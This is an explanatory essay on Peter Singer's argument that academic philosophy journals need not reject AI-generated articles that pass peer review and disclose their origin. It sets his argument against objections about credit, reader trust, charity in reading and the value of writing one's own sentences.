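# Peter Singer, the Journal of Controversial Ideas and the publication of AI-generated articles

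## What Singer wrote and what the journal does

Peter Singer is an Australian moral philosopher, best known for his writing on animals and on global poverty. He is also one of the three editors of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, an academic journal for arguments that some people would find offensive, immoral or dangerous. In November 2026 Project Syndicate, a service that distributes opinion articles to newspapers, published an essay in which he asked whether journals are right to refuse articles that an artificial intelligence system has written. In fields like his own, he thinks, they are not. If the best available reviewers, human and AI, agree that such an article meets the journal's standard, and if readers learn how it came to be, he sees no reason to reject it. An Australian blog reprinted the essay in full, as Your Democracy's *why reject the best?*

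Singer came to the question through his own editorial work. He reports that the journal, like many others, now receives submissions that AI systems have written substantially or entirely. The editors have begun to use Pangram, a commercial AI detector that estimates how much of a text an AI system wrote. He trusts it because it made almost no errors on longer texts in a 2025 test. He does not say how many AI-written submissions the journal has received, when the screening began, or what the editors do with a paper that Pangram flags. He also does not report that the journal has published any AI-generated article. The twelve papers in its May 2026 issue, listed with their abstracts in the Journal of Controversial Ideas' *Table of Contents* (2026), cover topics from trigger warnings to punishment as a just cause for war, and none is described in its abstract as the work of an AI system.

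Other editors describe the same influx. In a radio interview, Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler of the University of Pennsylvania, who edits a journal, called it "a little bit depressing and disheartening" to see colleagues submit articles written with AI. A commenter on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, remarked that about half of the AI-written papers seemed to make the same claim, that AI has built-in limits which prevent it from knowing anything or giving testimony. Editors can reject repetitive papers in the ordinary way, though doing so takes time. Singer's question, however, is about a paper that has passed review and that the editors would have accepted from a person.

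Singer writes that his answer is "my own view", which he is discussing with his co-editors, and not the view of the journal. He also limits it to publications like his, whose contributors are mostly philosophers, with others from the humanities and social sciences, and he leaves people in other fields to judge how far it applies to them. He gives no further reason for the limit. One possible reason is that most of the support for a philosophy article's claims is on the page, where a reader can check the premises and inferences, while a report of a laboratory experiment is worthless unless somebody carried the experiment out. That reason fits the social sciences less well, since a survey or a set of interviews also has to have taken place.

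### AI-generated and AI-assisted articles

Large language models (LLMs) write these submissions. They are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write new text in reply to instructions. Max Noichl of Utrecht University gives a rough account of how they work in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). The software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. As the text passes through the model, each list changes according to the tokens around it, so the numbers for "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing texts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to improve its predictions. To write, the model produces a token, adds it to the text so far and predicts again.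 Developers train it further to follow instructions, which results in products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A person can type a one-line request into such a product and receive a complete article, with a thesis, objections, replies and references.

From here on, an "AI-generated article" means one whose text an LLM wrote entirely or substantially, regardless of what a person contributed to the idea. Philosophy has at least one acknowledged case. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026), a post on the blog of the journal-indexing company Cabells, describes how *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article in August 2026 that an AI system had mostly written. The journal published it to start a debate.

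In an AI-assisted article, by contrast, a person writes the text and uses an LLM for supporting tasks. The editor of the journal *Ethics* gave examples in draft guidelines quoted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. An author might ask an AI tool for possible objections to a thesis, or have ChatGPT edit a finished text for clarity. The editor wanted authors to acknowledge both uses, and to acknowledge the editing much as they would thank a human copyeditor. Such an acknowledgement is a simple form of disclosure, a statement to editors and readers of how the author used AI.

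Many cases fall in between. Suppose a philosopher whose first language is Portuguese works on an argument for months, writes it up in rough notes, and has an LLM turn the notes into a journal-style article in English. The argument is hers, but the LLM wrote nearly all the sentences. Because the definition depends on who wrote the text, her article counts as AI-generated, although it has little in common with an article generated from a one-line request. A detector may not help classify it. Noichl notes in Daily Nous that AI editing, translation and full generation remain hard to tell apart, especially in very short texts.

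The same difficulty affects any attempt to count. Noichl ran an AI detector over a sample of 11,957 published philosophy papers and estimated that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. He looked for any passage that appeared to have been generated or processed by an AI model, so the figure includes papers polished or translated with AI as well as papers that no person wrote, and shouldn't be read as the share of AI-generated articles. It does suggest that editors in philosophy already publish a good deal of text with some AI involvement, and Noichl finds that the share of such work is rising.

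An editor would like to know who or what supplied each paper's ideas, arguments and wording. Singer proposes asking contributors to state their role, which might be anything from author to an agent who only submitted the paper and dealt with the editors. The editors would check the statement against the best available evidence, which at present is Pangram's estimate.

### A journal for controversial arguments

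Singer founded the journal with two other philosophers, Jeff McMahan of Oxford and Francesca Minerva of Milan. They announced it in the autumn of 2018 and published the first issue in April 2021. It is open access and funded by donations. Daily Nous' *Journal of Controversial Ideas Publishes Inaugural Issue* quotes the founders' reasons for starting it. They argued that the conclusions of academic articles now circulate on social media without the reasons for them and reach people who are likely to respond with outrage. They said that some academics receive death threats and others fear for their careers. They saw more serious threats inside the universities, where students, and sometimes faculty, call for lectures to be cancelled and colleagues to be dismissed.

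By the first issue, the editors had received 91 submissions. They had rejected 68, were still considering 13 and had accepted 10, or about one in eight of those they had decided on. Three of the ten articles appeared under pseudonyms.

Five years later, the founders still described the journal's purpose in the same way. In *Editorial*, McMahan, Minerva and Singer (2026) marked the anniversary with "mixed feelings" because they had intended the journal as an "interim solution for a temporary problem", and the problem remained. They gave the example of a petition against the hiring of the philosopher Nathan Cofnas at Ghent, which over 2,000 people signed in March 2026 because of his views about group differences in IQ. The May editorial does not mention AI, but six months later Singer wrote that he and his co-editors had started to discuss AI-generated articles.

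On the journal's home page, McMahan, Minerva and Singer say they hope the option to publish under a pseudonym will encourage readers to attend to an article's arguments and evidence "rather than to who wrote it". Someone who takes that attitude to human authors could easily come to share Singer's view of AI-generated articles. But a pseudonymous article has a human author who thought the argument through, can answer the editors' questions and may later claim the work, while an AI-generated article may have no such person behind it.

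The Journal of Controversial Ideas requires only an email address from authors who do not wish to identify themselves, and it assigns a pseudonym if it accepts the paper. Its instructions explain how to strip hidden information from the file, recommend an encrypted email service and a separate address without the author's name, and mention that authors may also hide their location online. These precautions are sensible for someone who fears for their job, but they also mean that the editors cannot look up the author's earlier work or ask a colleague about the paper. They can judge where it came from only by the text and what the author tells them.

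### From submission to decision

In peer review, experts assess a submission and advise the editors whether to publish it. At most journals an editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it immediately, which is called desk rejection. The editor sends the remaining papers to reviewers, who usually work without pay and write reports recommending acceptance, revision or rejection. Authors then revise promising papers, often more than once, before the editor decides.

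The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* follows this pattern with some additions. Under its editorial policies, the editor-in-chief first reviews each paper, partly to determine whether the subject suits the journal. The paper then goes to blind review, for which the editors expect to have at least two reviewers. Every author, pseudonymous or not, must remove names, affiliations and references to their own earlier work. The three editors make the final decision, based mainly on the reviewers' comments and judgments, and they also ask qualified members of the editorial board for advice. The twelve papers of May 2026 took from two to almost twenty-one months to go from receipt to acceptance.

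The editors ask whether a paper is "sufficiently well-argued to contribute to our understanding of the relevant topic", not whether its claims are true, so they may accept a paper whose conclusion they all reject. It is unusual to state such a test so openly. The editors also look for original and interesting ideas. They apply these criteria to the paper, without considering the qualifications of the person who submitted it.

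Such a criterion relies heavily on the reviewers. In the comments under Daily Nous's report on the first issue, Patrick Lin asked what safeguards would keep the journal from boosting dangerous conspiracy theories, and doubted that the approval of two to four peers was enough. Robert Gressis replied that peer review was the safeguard, and wondered why this journal should be more at risk than others. Singer's proposal also relies on peer review, but he counts AI systems among the reviewers whose agreement would justify publication. The journal's policies do not mention AI reviewers.

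Neither the editorial policies of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, as they stood in September 2026, nor its February 2026 instructions for authors contain a rule on AI-written submissions, though the instructions are detailed enough to cap manuscripts at 12,000 words and specify the line spacing. The closest thing to an obstacle is a general requirement in the journal's *Publication ethics and malpractice statement* that authors make a substantive contribution to the manuscript. A person who merely passed on an LLM's text would struggle to meet this requirement.

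The editors have a detector but have not announced a policy on what to do with its results. Singer says they are discussing whether it is right to assume that journals should not publish articles known to be substantially AI-generated, but he does not report what McMahan or Minerva thinks. Even if both came to agree with him, the editors would have to work out how his proposal fits the existing procedure. Singer wants the contributor's role and the detector's estimate to appear alongside an accepted article, but he does not say whether reviewers would see them before writing their reports. Reviewers who saw them might judge the paper more harshly, or more leniently, than the same text from an unknown person. Otherwise, they would review it without knowing that an LLM had written it, in keeping with the purpose of blind review.

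## The argument from quality

Singer's argument takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay that Your Democracy reprinted, and it ends with a question about an article that has passed review: "why should we reject it?" Set out step by step, with "provenance" meaning how a text came to be, the argument is this:

1. Academic journals exist to advance knowledge and understanding by publishing the best work in a field.
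2. The criteria that reviewers apply pick out the articles that do this.
3. An AI-generated article could meet those criteria in the judgment of the best reviewers available, human and AI.
4. If the journal discloses the article's provenance, nobody takes credit for work they did not do.

Therefore, the fact that an AI system generated such an article is no reason for a journal to reject it. Editors who accept this conclusion could still reject an AI-generated article for other reasons, such as a subject that doesn't suit the journal, as they would a human-written one.

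Singer offers the first premise as his own view of what journals are for. It matches the home page of the Journal of Controversial Ideas, where McMahan, Minerva and Singer say that they aim to publish papers likely to advance knowledge and that the quality of the arguments is the main criterion. The journal's editorial policies also fit the premise well enough, although they describe the aim as enabling people to publish controversial ideas. That sounds like a service to authors, which an LLM wouldn't need because it has no career to protect, but the editors offer it largely for the sake of knowledge. Their reason is that frightened authors might otherwise withhold arguments that could improve our understanding.

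To support the second premise, Singer lists the faults for which reviewers reject articles. They reject articles that are poorly written, make imprecise claims or say little that is both new and important. They also reject articles that use weak arguments, draw on disputable evidence, overlook objections or answer them badly, or misrepresent the positions they attack. The remaining articles should be worth the time editors spend selecting them and readers spend reading them.

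A reviewer who knows the literature can look for all of these faults without knowing who wrote the article, although checking the quality of the writing is now less informative. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought. This did little harm when writing well was difficult, but anyone can now generate competent academic prose. Reviewers can still send a paper back for bad writing, but they can no longer infer much about the argument from good writing. The second premise therefore rests mainly on the harder checks, such as those for novelty, strength of argument and fairness to opponents.

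Singer asks what should follow if an AI-generated article met this standard, without trying to prove that one already has, so the third premise need only describe a real possibility. But the premise's condition is that reviewers agree that the article is good enough, and reviewers make mistakes. If they miss more faults in fluent AI-generated text than in human text, their agreement is weaker evidence of quality for an AI-generated article.

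The fourth premise answers the familiar complaint that people who claim to have written an AI-generated article are misrepresenting their achievement. Singer grants this, but replies that it is an objection to hiding the article's origin, not to publishing it. A contributor who declares that she only supplied the prompt does not overstate what she did. This answers the complaint well if the declaration is true, but it does not address any other complaint.

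### The unstated premise

The four premises give a journal a good reason to publish the article and remove one reason against publishing it. But a journal might have other reasons to refuse. The conclusion therefore follows only if no other purpose of journals, and no drawback of publishing the article, outweighs the gain in knowledge, which is a premise Singer does not state.

Singer's own journal, the Journal of Controversial Ideas, does not treat quality as sufficient for publication. Under its editorial policies, the editors refuse papers with information that could pose a material danger, such as instructions for creating biological weapons. They decide case by case what counts as dangerous, and consult outside experts if necessary. They would reject a dangerous paper even if it were rigorous and added a good deal to knowledge. Someone who wants to exclude AI-generated articles has to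 show that their origin, or the practice of publishing them, is also a strong enough reason to reject them.

Most objections arise at this point because the stated premises are hard to deny. Few people dispute that journals exist to advance knowledge, and it becomes harder every year to insist that an AI system could never write a good article. A critic can accept all four premises and still say that journals have other purposes, or that publishing AI-generated articles does too much harm.

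Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Publication* that publication has always certified both that a claim meets the field's standards and that a qualified human contributed enough to claim the work. They list credentials, membership of a community and the allocation of resources as further functions. The credential matters a great deal in philosophy. *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, describes how the leading journals produce prestige by accepting very few papers, and how universities use that prestige as a signal in hiring and promotion. If journals accept AI-generated articles, a publication becomes weaker evidence that the person behind it can do philosophy.

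Neither source treats this as a reason to refuse such articles. Lu and colleagues would have reviewers certify the quality of every paper regardless of origin, then grade separately whether an automated system could have produced it at the time. The blogger would be sad to lose the recognition of his peers, but thinks the growth of knowledge may well outweigh the loss. These are judgments about how much the other purposes of publication matter compared with knowledge, and Singer makes no such judgment in his essay.

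Some of the possible harms are losses of knowledge, which Singer would have to count even if the only purpose of journals were to advance knowledge. Richardson (2026), in *In the AI era, the human struggle*, argues much as Singer does that how a contribution was produced does not affect its value if it is sound, well grounded and accurately cited. He makes an exception for the training of new researchers, who he says need to struggle with the literature to develop their abilities. A reader replied below the article that established scholars need the struggle too, because the points where they get stuck often lead to later work. If the reader is right, a policy that encouraged scholars to hand over their writing to AI could slow the growth of knowledge even if every article published under it was good.

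Singer ends with a question, leaving his critics to name the reason that outweighs the gain. That is fair up to a point, since nobody can refute every possible reason in advance. He says he hopes to learn of good reasons against his view, though he suspects that human pride explains some of the resistance. But to defend the unstated premise, somebody has to weigh the known objections.

### Two earlier arguments

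In *Publishing Robots*, a draft in the online archive PhilArchive, the philosophers Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if an AI system can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should "strongly consider" publishing it. By "excellent" they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. In their view, the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to disseminate such papers. To support this, they cite the mission statements of leading journals, such as *Mind*, which aims to publish the best philosophy in a variety of fields. They also offer a thought experiment in which Bob wakes in the night to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He submits it with a cover letter explaining what happened, and the editors accept the paper before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most readers to agree that the journal should publish it. They would say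 the same if Bob had thrown his laptop down the stairs and the fall had typed the paper.

The staircase version is closer to an AI-generated article, since a paper that Bob wrote asleep may still draw on his years of thinking about philosophy. In both versions the paper is a rare accident, so an editor can publish it without considering what would happen if thousands of people owned such laptops. The example makes it plausible that a paper can deserve publication even if nobody consciously wrote it, but it does not help much in deciding how a journal should treat a steady supply of such papers.

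Eva and colleagues also consider the rival view that journals exist to help hiring committees find good researchers. They imagine an undergraduate, Nikita, whose career prospects will greatly improve if a top journal publishes her term paper, and they rightly say that the editors should ignore this. They add that something like journals would exist even in a utopia where nobody needed a job. These examples support putting knowledge first among a journal's purposes, but they do not show that the signal to hiring committees has no weight. Editors who ignore the career effects of individual papers also help to keep publication a fair signal across all papers, and a rule admitting AI-generated articles would affect that signal as a whole.

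Eva and colleagues are much more specific than Singer about the expected benefits. They think AI systems will become good at noticing when philosophers are talking past one another, overlooking theoretical possibilities or unaware of relevant work in other fields. Such systems could survey literatures too large for any person to read, which would show researchers what their field has already established. The systems might also introduce new concepts that help philosophers avoid groupthink, and could contribute proofs in formal areas such as decision theory. Eva and colleagues compare philosophy with chess, where computers have played better than any human for years and the game has become more popular. However, chess players still compete against each other in tournaments that exclude computers. The comparison therefore supports using AI to improve human philosophy more than it supports publishing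 AI-generated work alongside human work.

Their defence of the unstated premise goes well beyond Singer's essay. They grant, for the sake of argument, that AI-generated papers might crowd humans out of the journals entirely, but reply that people would still do philosophy by teaching, discussing and writing elsewhere, and that hiring committees would learn to judge candidates by other achievements. They admit that in the short run a philosopher one paper short of tenure could lose her job, but they expect universities to adjust.

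In other respects, Eva and colleagues are more cautious than Singer. Their phrase "strongly consider" leaves room for human-only issues and for journals that accept only human authors, as some accept only undergraduates. They would require a person to vouch for each AI-generated paper and would limit how many a journal reviews. They also allow exceptions to judging papers by their quality. They say a journal might refuse an excellent paper because its author turned out to be a famous serial killer or because someone obtained its findings nefariously. Since both exceptions depend on where the paper came from, Eva and colleagues cannot hold that origin never matters to publication, only that an AI origin is not a serious enough defect.

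*Forget Plagiarism*, Savulescu and Schuklenk's November 2025 editorial in *Bioethics*, raises similar questions, starting from the problem of stolen text. They think editors should give up the concept of plagiarism because an author can now have an LLM reword someone else's work until no software can prove the theft. Editors would instead assess originality, contribution and utility. Originality is how new the person's aims and the resulting work are. Contribution is what the person did to develop the aims, gather evidence or reason towards the result. Utility is the value of the knowledge the work adds.

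These criteria reflect two values that Singer's argument does not separate. The first is the promotion of knowledge, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether an LLM, a human or both produced an output. Savulescu and Schuklenk go further than Singer. They say that using LLMs ethically might even be morally required, because promoting knowledge is the primary goal of academic research, whereas Singer asks only that editors not reject the results. The second value is human achievement. Universities and funders need to evaluate people to distribute salaries, grants and status, and how much praise a person deserves depends partly on how much they controlled the outcome. Someone who obtained a superb article from a one-line prompt would score highly on utility but close to zero on contribution.

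Savulescu and Schuklenk say that utility is plausibly more important, but they do not otherwise settle how to weigh the two values, and the unstated premise requires that comparison. Journals could avoid it by judging only the work and leaving other institutions to judge the person. Schuklenk, who has edited *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, takes this position in a later commentary, *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026). He argues that a journal certifies that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution, and that anonymous review already removes information about authors because it is irrelevant to merit. Funders and hiring committees can investigate who deserves the credit.

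He would also stop trying to detect AI-generated text, but would still require an identifiable person to answer for each article. Singer's scheme relies on detection. If journals should judge content alone, it is not obvious why they should print an article's provenance beside it, as Singer proposes. Singer's reason is that readers would otherwise credit the contributor with writing it. That is a concern about achievement, so Singer does not leave achievement entirely to other institutions.

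### Three test cases

Suppose a person and an LLM produce the same article, word for word, and a journal receives only one of the two. Singer's premises imply that the journal should make the same decision whichever version it receives. Every fault on his list depends on what the text contains and how it compares with the existing literature, so the two versions would have the same faults and differ only in the declaration printed beside the article.

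Hadari and Koberda (2026) discuss such a pair of papers in mathematics in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. A journal had asked one of the two authors for an opinion on a paper whose author had vaguely disclosed some help from AI, and he came to suspect that an AI system had generated all of it. They report that he felt uneasy, although he did not object to using AI in research and doubts about correctness could not explain the feeling. They explain that readers used to presume that somebody had engaged with the ideas in a paper, and that an AI origin undermines this presumption. They concede that a person may write a paper mechanically, with little understanding, or study an AI-generated result deeply. They also grant that a paper's origin need not affect the knowledge it provides, which is enough to support Singer's verdict on the identical texts.

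An article's origin can still be evidence about faults that nobody has found. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that he has better reason to take an article seriously if a respected colleague chose its words than if the colleague merely approved an LLM's text. This could matter even after peer review. Suppose that reviewers accept 80 per cent of sound papers and 10 per cent of unsound ones. If half of the human submissions are sound, about 89 per cent of the accepted ones will be sound. If only a tenth of the AI-generated submissions are sound, about 47 per cent of the accepted ones will be. A journal in that position would have reason to review AI-generated submissions more strictly, but not to reject a sound one. Eva and colleagues would add that a philosophy article should contain the proof of its claims,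 so that readers can check them.

The identical texts are also a problem for Singer's plan to check declarations with a detector. Software that examines only the text must give both versions the same estimate, so it cannot confirm both an honest declaration that a person wrote the text and an honest declaration that an LLM did.

Suppose that reviewers have accepted an article under a person's name and the editors then learn that an LLM wrote it. The text is as good as before. If the contributor explains this before publication, as Bob does in his cover letter, Singer's premises imply that the journal should publish the article with an accurate declaration. If the contributor lied, he did wrong, but the article still advances knowledge, and the editors can correct the record. After publication, the same reasoning supports a correction rather than a retraction.

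The rules that apply to Singer's journal conflict with the argument from quality. The ethics statement of the Journal of Controversial Ideas limits retractions to the grounds specified by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an organisation that advises journals. COPE revised those grounds in September 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, it now recommends retraction for any form of misrepresentation, including undisclosed involvement of AI. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the purpose stated in COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), which is to correct the literature and warn readers of unreliable findings, not to punish authors. A sound philosophical argument does not become unreliable when its byline turns out to be false. An earlier version of COPE's guidance was closer to Singer's reasoning,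 since it advised against retraction in most cases where people disputed the authorship but had no reason to doubt the findings.

It may also be unclear whether there was any misrepresentation. The journal requires authors to make a substantive contribution, but this may consist of ideas alone, so a person who supplied the central idea could honestly claim to have made such a contribution even if an LLM wrote every sentence. When a contributor plainly lies, there is a practical argument for retraction. If the only penalty for a false declaration is having it corrected, a contributor who lies risks little more than embarrassment, and a pseudonymous contributor risks even less. Singer has reason to want some penalty, since his fourth premise depends on true declarations. But editors could penalize the contributor instead, for instance by refusing further submissions, and leave the article in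 place.

Finally, suppose that an AI-generated article is slightly better than a human one and that the editors have time for only one of them. Singer's first premise is that journals should publish the best work, so it favours the AI-generated article however small the difference. The two would rarely compete for space, because the Journal of Controversial Ideas has no fixed number of places to fill. It publishes as often as it receives enough good submissions, and Savulescu and Schuklenk observe that online journals no longer run out of pages. But reviewers' time is scarce, so the human author might wait months longer for a decision or receive a desk rejection that a less busy editor would not have sent.

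Editors do not know which of two submissions is better until reviewers have read both, so they must estimate what each paper is likely to add when they assign reviewers. Schuklenk reports that some authors send *Bioethics* two or three article-length manuscripts a week, on a wide range of topics. If such submissions are seldom good, Singer's concern with articles that are worth the time would justify reviewing them last. His premises favour an AI-generated article once it is known to be better, but they also allow editors to be reluctant to look for one.

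A small difference in quality also makes the unstated premise harder to defend. If human achievement has any weight, it could justify choosing a human-written article over a slightly better AI-generated one, even for someone who agrees with Savulescu and Schuklenk that utility is more important. The limits that Eva and colleagues propose could have the same effect. They suggest, among other things, that a journal limit the number of AI-generated submissions it reviews each year, so that such papers don't swamp it. A journal that had reached its limit in October would turn away the better article and review the human one.

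## Whether it matters that a person did the thinking

A reader can accept that disclosure removes the deception and still feel that an article lacks something if nobody thought it through. Several philosophers have tried to say what it lacks. Some of their arguments concern readers, who must decide what to read and how far to trust it. Others concern scholars, who may learn less if they let AI do the writing.

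### Origin as evidence of quality

Eric Schwitzgebel, of the University of California, Riverside, thinks that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. He calls his argument, which Daily Nous reproduced in July 2026, "meta-epistemological", because it concerns evidence about evidence. An article presents evidence for a view, and the article's origin is evidence of how good that evidence is. He reasons roughly as follows:

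1. Readers lack the time and expertise to judge every text on its merits alone, so they need other evidence of what to read and how far to trust it.
2. Human experts think better than LLMs, and their expertise guides their choice of words, partly without their noticing.
3. An expert who only approves an LLM's text does not bring the same expertise to it.
4. Journals increasingly serve to tell readers which work deserves their attention.

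The first three premises imply that a text deserves more attention if a human expert wrote it, even if an LLM would have produced exactly the same words. Schwitzgebel adds the fourth and concludes that journals should reject AI-written articles. He does not object to every use of LLMs in philosophical writing.

His defence of the third premise is the most original part of the argument. People search for the right word when they write, but easily accept an approximate one when they read a finished draft. They also can't check a draft for everything that influences their own phrasing, because they aren't aware of all of it. For example, an expert on punishment might naturally write that an offender is "liable" to punishment, and avoid "deserves" because it belongs to a different theory. She could still accept "deserves" in an LLM's draft and end up defending a position she doesn't hold.

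The second premise may not stay true for long, if it is true now. One commenter saw some "anthropocentric self-satisfaction" in it. The philosopher Daniel Greco, quoted in Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026), did several months of paid work for AI companies and was struck by how hard it is to catch the most advanced models in philosophical blunders. Avoiding blunders is a lower standard than writing something worth publishing, so Greco's experience does not refute the premise, but philosophers can no longer support it just by pointing to silly mistakes.

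Several commenters under the Daily Nous post questioned the step from the premises to a rule for journals. Dale Miller agreed that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper he finds online. But he thought that once *Ethics* has published a paper, its publication is such strong evidence that it hardly matters whether the author is human. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that published papers vary greatly in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any reviewer. Miller granted that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he saw no clear reason to prefer a paper by a human he knows nothing about to one by an AI system. Readers of a pseudonymous article in Singer's journal likewise know nothing about the person who wrote it.

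Grumpy Logician is right that an article's origin still matters after publication, at least while reviewers make mistakes and AI-generated submissions are worse on average. But Singer would print the origin beside the article, which gives readers the evidence Schwitzgebel wants them to have. Those who share his doubts could skip the article or read it more suspiciously. The argument therefore supports labelling AI-generated articles more than rejecting them. The label would help less when readers see the article only in a bibliography, where the journal's name makes it look as credible as any other article it publishes.

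The argument is also in tension with blind review. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that an author's reputation is evidence of quality too, yet journals hide it from reviewers. He needs to explain why journals should act on the fact that an LLM wrote a paper when they ignore the fact that a famous philosopher did. One answer is that blind review protects people from unfair treatment, and an LLM can't be treated unfairly. Jessie Ewesmont made a similar point in the discussion, arguing that AI isn't a person and so can't be discriminated against. However, a human contributor may have spent months on the ideas in an AI-generated article, and fairness to that person still matters.

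Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but opposed making human authorship a condition of acceptance. He argued that without a public way to verify it, editors would rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human. Authors would then need either a reputation for honesty or a style that the editors recognise, and peer review would become less anonymous. That would be a serious problem for a journal that offers pseudonyms to people who are afraid to use their names.

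Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, would still be worth reading if an AI system had found it. Kris Rhodes answered that it would, but that readers first have to decide what to do when a computer merely claims to have a solution, and he would not read such a solution. A real case followed in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with the help of AI. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, noted that Alpöge's announcement was "clearly and beautifully human" even though the work was AI-assisted. The AI system's part in the work did not make it worthless, and mathematicians had a colleague's word that the proof was worth their time, which is the kind of evidence Schwitzgebel values.

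Rhodes and Patrick Lin thought philosophy differs from mathematics because nobody can formally check most philosophical claims. Braham replied that philosophers can check some of them, such as Kant's claim that his formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent. This suggests that who or what wrote an article matters more for some articles than for others. A reader who can follow a short proof that two principles conflict hardly needs to know who wrote it. But if an article depends on a fair summary of forty other works, few readers will look them all up, so most must rely on whoever wrote the summary.

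### Charity towards the writer

Readers of difficult philosophy often have to work out what a passage means before they can judge it. They usually follow the principle of charity, choosing the most reasonable interpretation the words allow. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI prose exploits this habit. In *Show Us the Prompts* (Quillette, 2026), he reports that he loses interest in an argumentative essay as soon as he learns that a machine wrote it. He does not react this way to AI-generated poems, stories and jokes, and often enjoys them more once he knows their origin.

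In a blog post with the same title, Boudry says that bad AI writing is subtler than bad human writing, because a reader has to go slowly through each sentence to notice that there is "nobody home". His argument seems to be that readers make the effort to read charitably because they trust that the writer had something in mind, and that an LLM can produce prose that readers trust in the same way although nobody had anything in mind. Readers then waste their effort, or they invent a meaning and credit the text with it.

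Two commenters in the Daily Nous discussion recognised the experience. One, who used the name Meme, had given Claude a half-written paper to see how it would continue, and found some of the reasoning hard to follow. Meme was not confident that it made sense at all, and realised how much trust human authors had always received by default. The other, Ewesmont, used to struggle through hard passages, assuming the author had meant something, but now worries that they will turn out to be LLM nonsense.

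Disclosure would address part of Boudry's complaint, because his main demand is for more transparency. He has published AI-written pieces himself, always with a disclaimer. In one, a reply to a critic, the disclaimer came in the final paragraph, and he heard that most readers had suspected nothing until then. A journal that wants disclosure to guide its readers should therefore put the label where they will see it before reading the article.

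But Meme knew from the start that Claude had written the passage, and still could not trust it. Disclosure stops readers from trusting a text by mistake, but doesn't give them a reason to trust it. Readers might therefore be less patient with an honestly labelled article than it deserves, particularly if its best idea is also its hardest. Peer review is the best reply to this. If two reviewers have worked through a difficult passage and found that it makes sense, later readers have a reason to persevere, whoever wrote it. The reviewers themselves would have no such reassurance, though, and might be the first people to think seriously about the passage.

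Boudry would also like writers to publish their prompts, the instructions they gave the LLM, which Singer's proposal does not require. A prompt can show how much thought went into a text before the LLM wrote it, and readers would have reason to be more patient with a text generated from pages of detailed notes than with one generated from a single line. Boudry once spent less than a minute generating a reply to an opinion article that he believed to be AI-generated, and he posted the reply without reading it. He labelled it as AI-generated, but that gave nobody a reason to read it. Singer does not suggest that disclosure alone makes an article worth reading, and his proposal relies on reviewers to exclude pieces like Boudry's reply.

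### Writing one's own sentences

Daniel Kodsi, who edits *The Philosophers' Magazine*, rejects the assumption that a writer should produce every sentence alone. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) quotes his defence of AI-supported writing at length before replying to it. Kodsi says that writers have always relied on teachers, editors, style guides and stock phrases, and he regards AI as another such support. He argues that the purpose of writing is to communicate, so readers should care mainly whether a text is true, useful or illuminating. In academic work too, he says, "what matters is the research, not the researcher", and research assistants, editors and reviewers already contribute a great deal to it.

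The academic writing teacher and coach who wrote the reply disagrees about why scholars publish, and argues that they use journals mainly to expose their results to criticism from qualified peers. Good ideas would circulate anyway, through working papers, conferences and emails. Peers can correct the researcher as well as the paper, which matters because somebody has to stop using a faulty method. Writing also prepares scholars for correction. When they set out in their own paragraphs how each claim supports the next, they connect their beliefs clearly enough to revise one without throwing out the rest.

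If this is right, Kodsi's comparison with editors and assistants fails in one respect. A scholar who asks an LLM for the whole article can skip working out how the argument fits together, which a scholar who receives an editor's comments still has to do. In a post for the twentieth anniversary of his blog, Schwitzgebel credits the habit of putting an idea into about a thousand words each week with keeping him thinking about new things and testing the limits of his ideas (The Splintered Mind, 2026). This is one successful writer's testimony, and he might have learned as much by arguing with an LLM and revising its drafts.

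Kodsi could reply that scholars can criticise an article no matter who wrote it. If an AI-generated article contains a bad inference, another philosopher can publish a refutation, and everyone who believed the article can change their mind. The reply in Inframethodology is more convincing as advice to scholars who speak as authorities on a subject, whom the public expects to have exposed their own thinking to criticism. A contributor who openly says that she only supplied a prompt does not claim that authority. This leaves open who should answer for the article's errors, but that question is about responsibility and would arise even if writing had no effect on the writer.

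The two kinds of objection appear together in *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argues that writing is an essential part of thinking, that AI writing is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice, and that unlabelled AI writing misleads people. Disclosure addresses only the last objection. Reviewers might catch the errors, though not easily, and neither review nor a label can replace the thinking the writer skipped.

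### Knowledge and understanding

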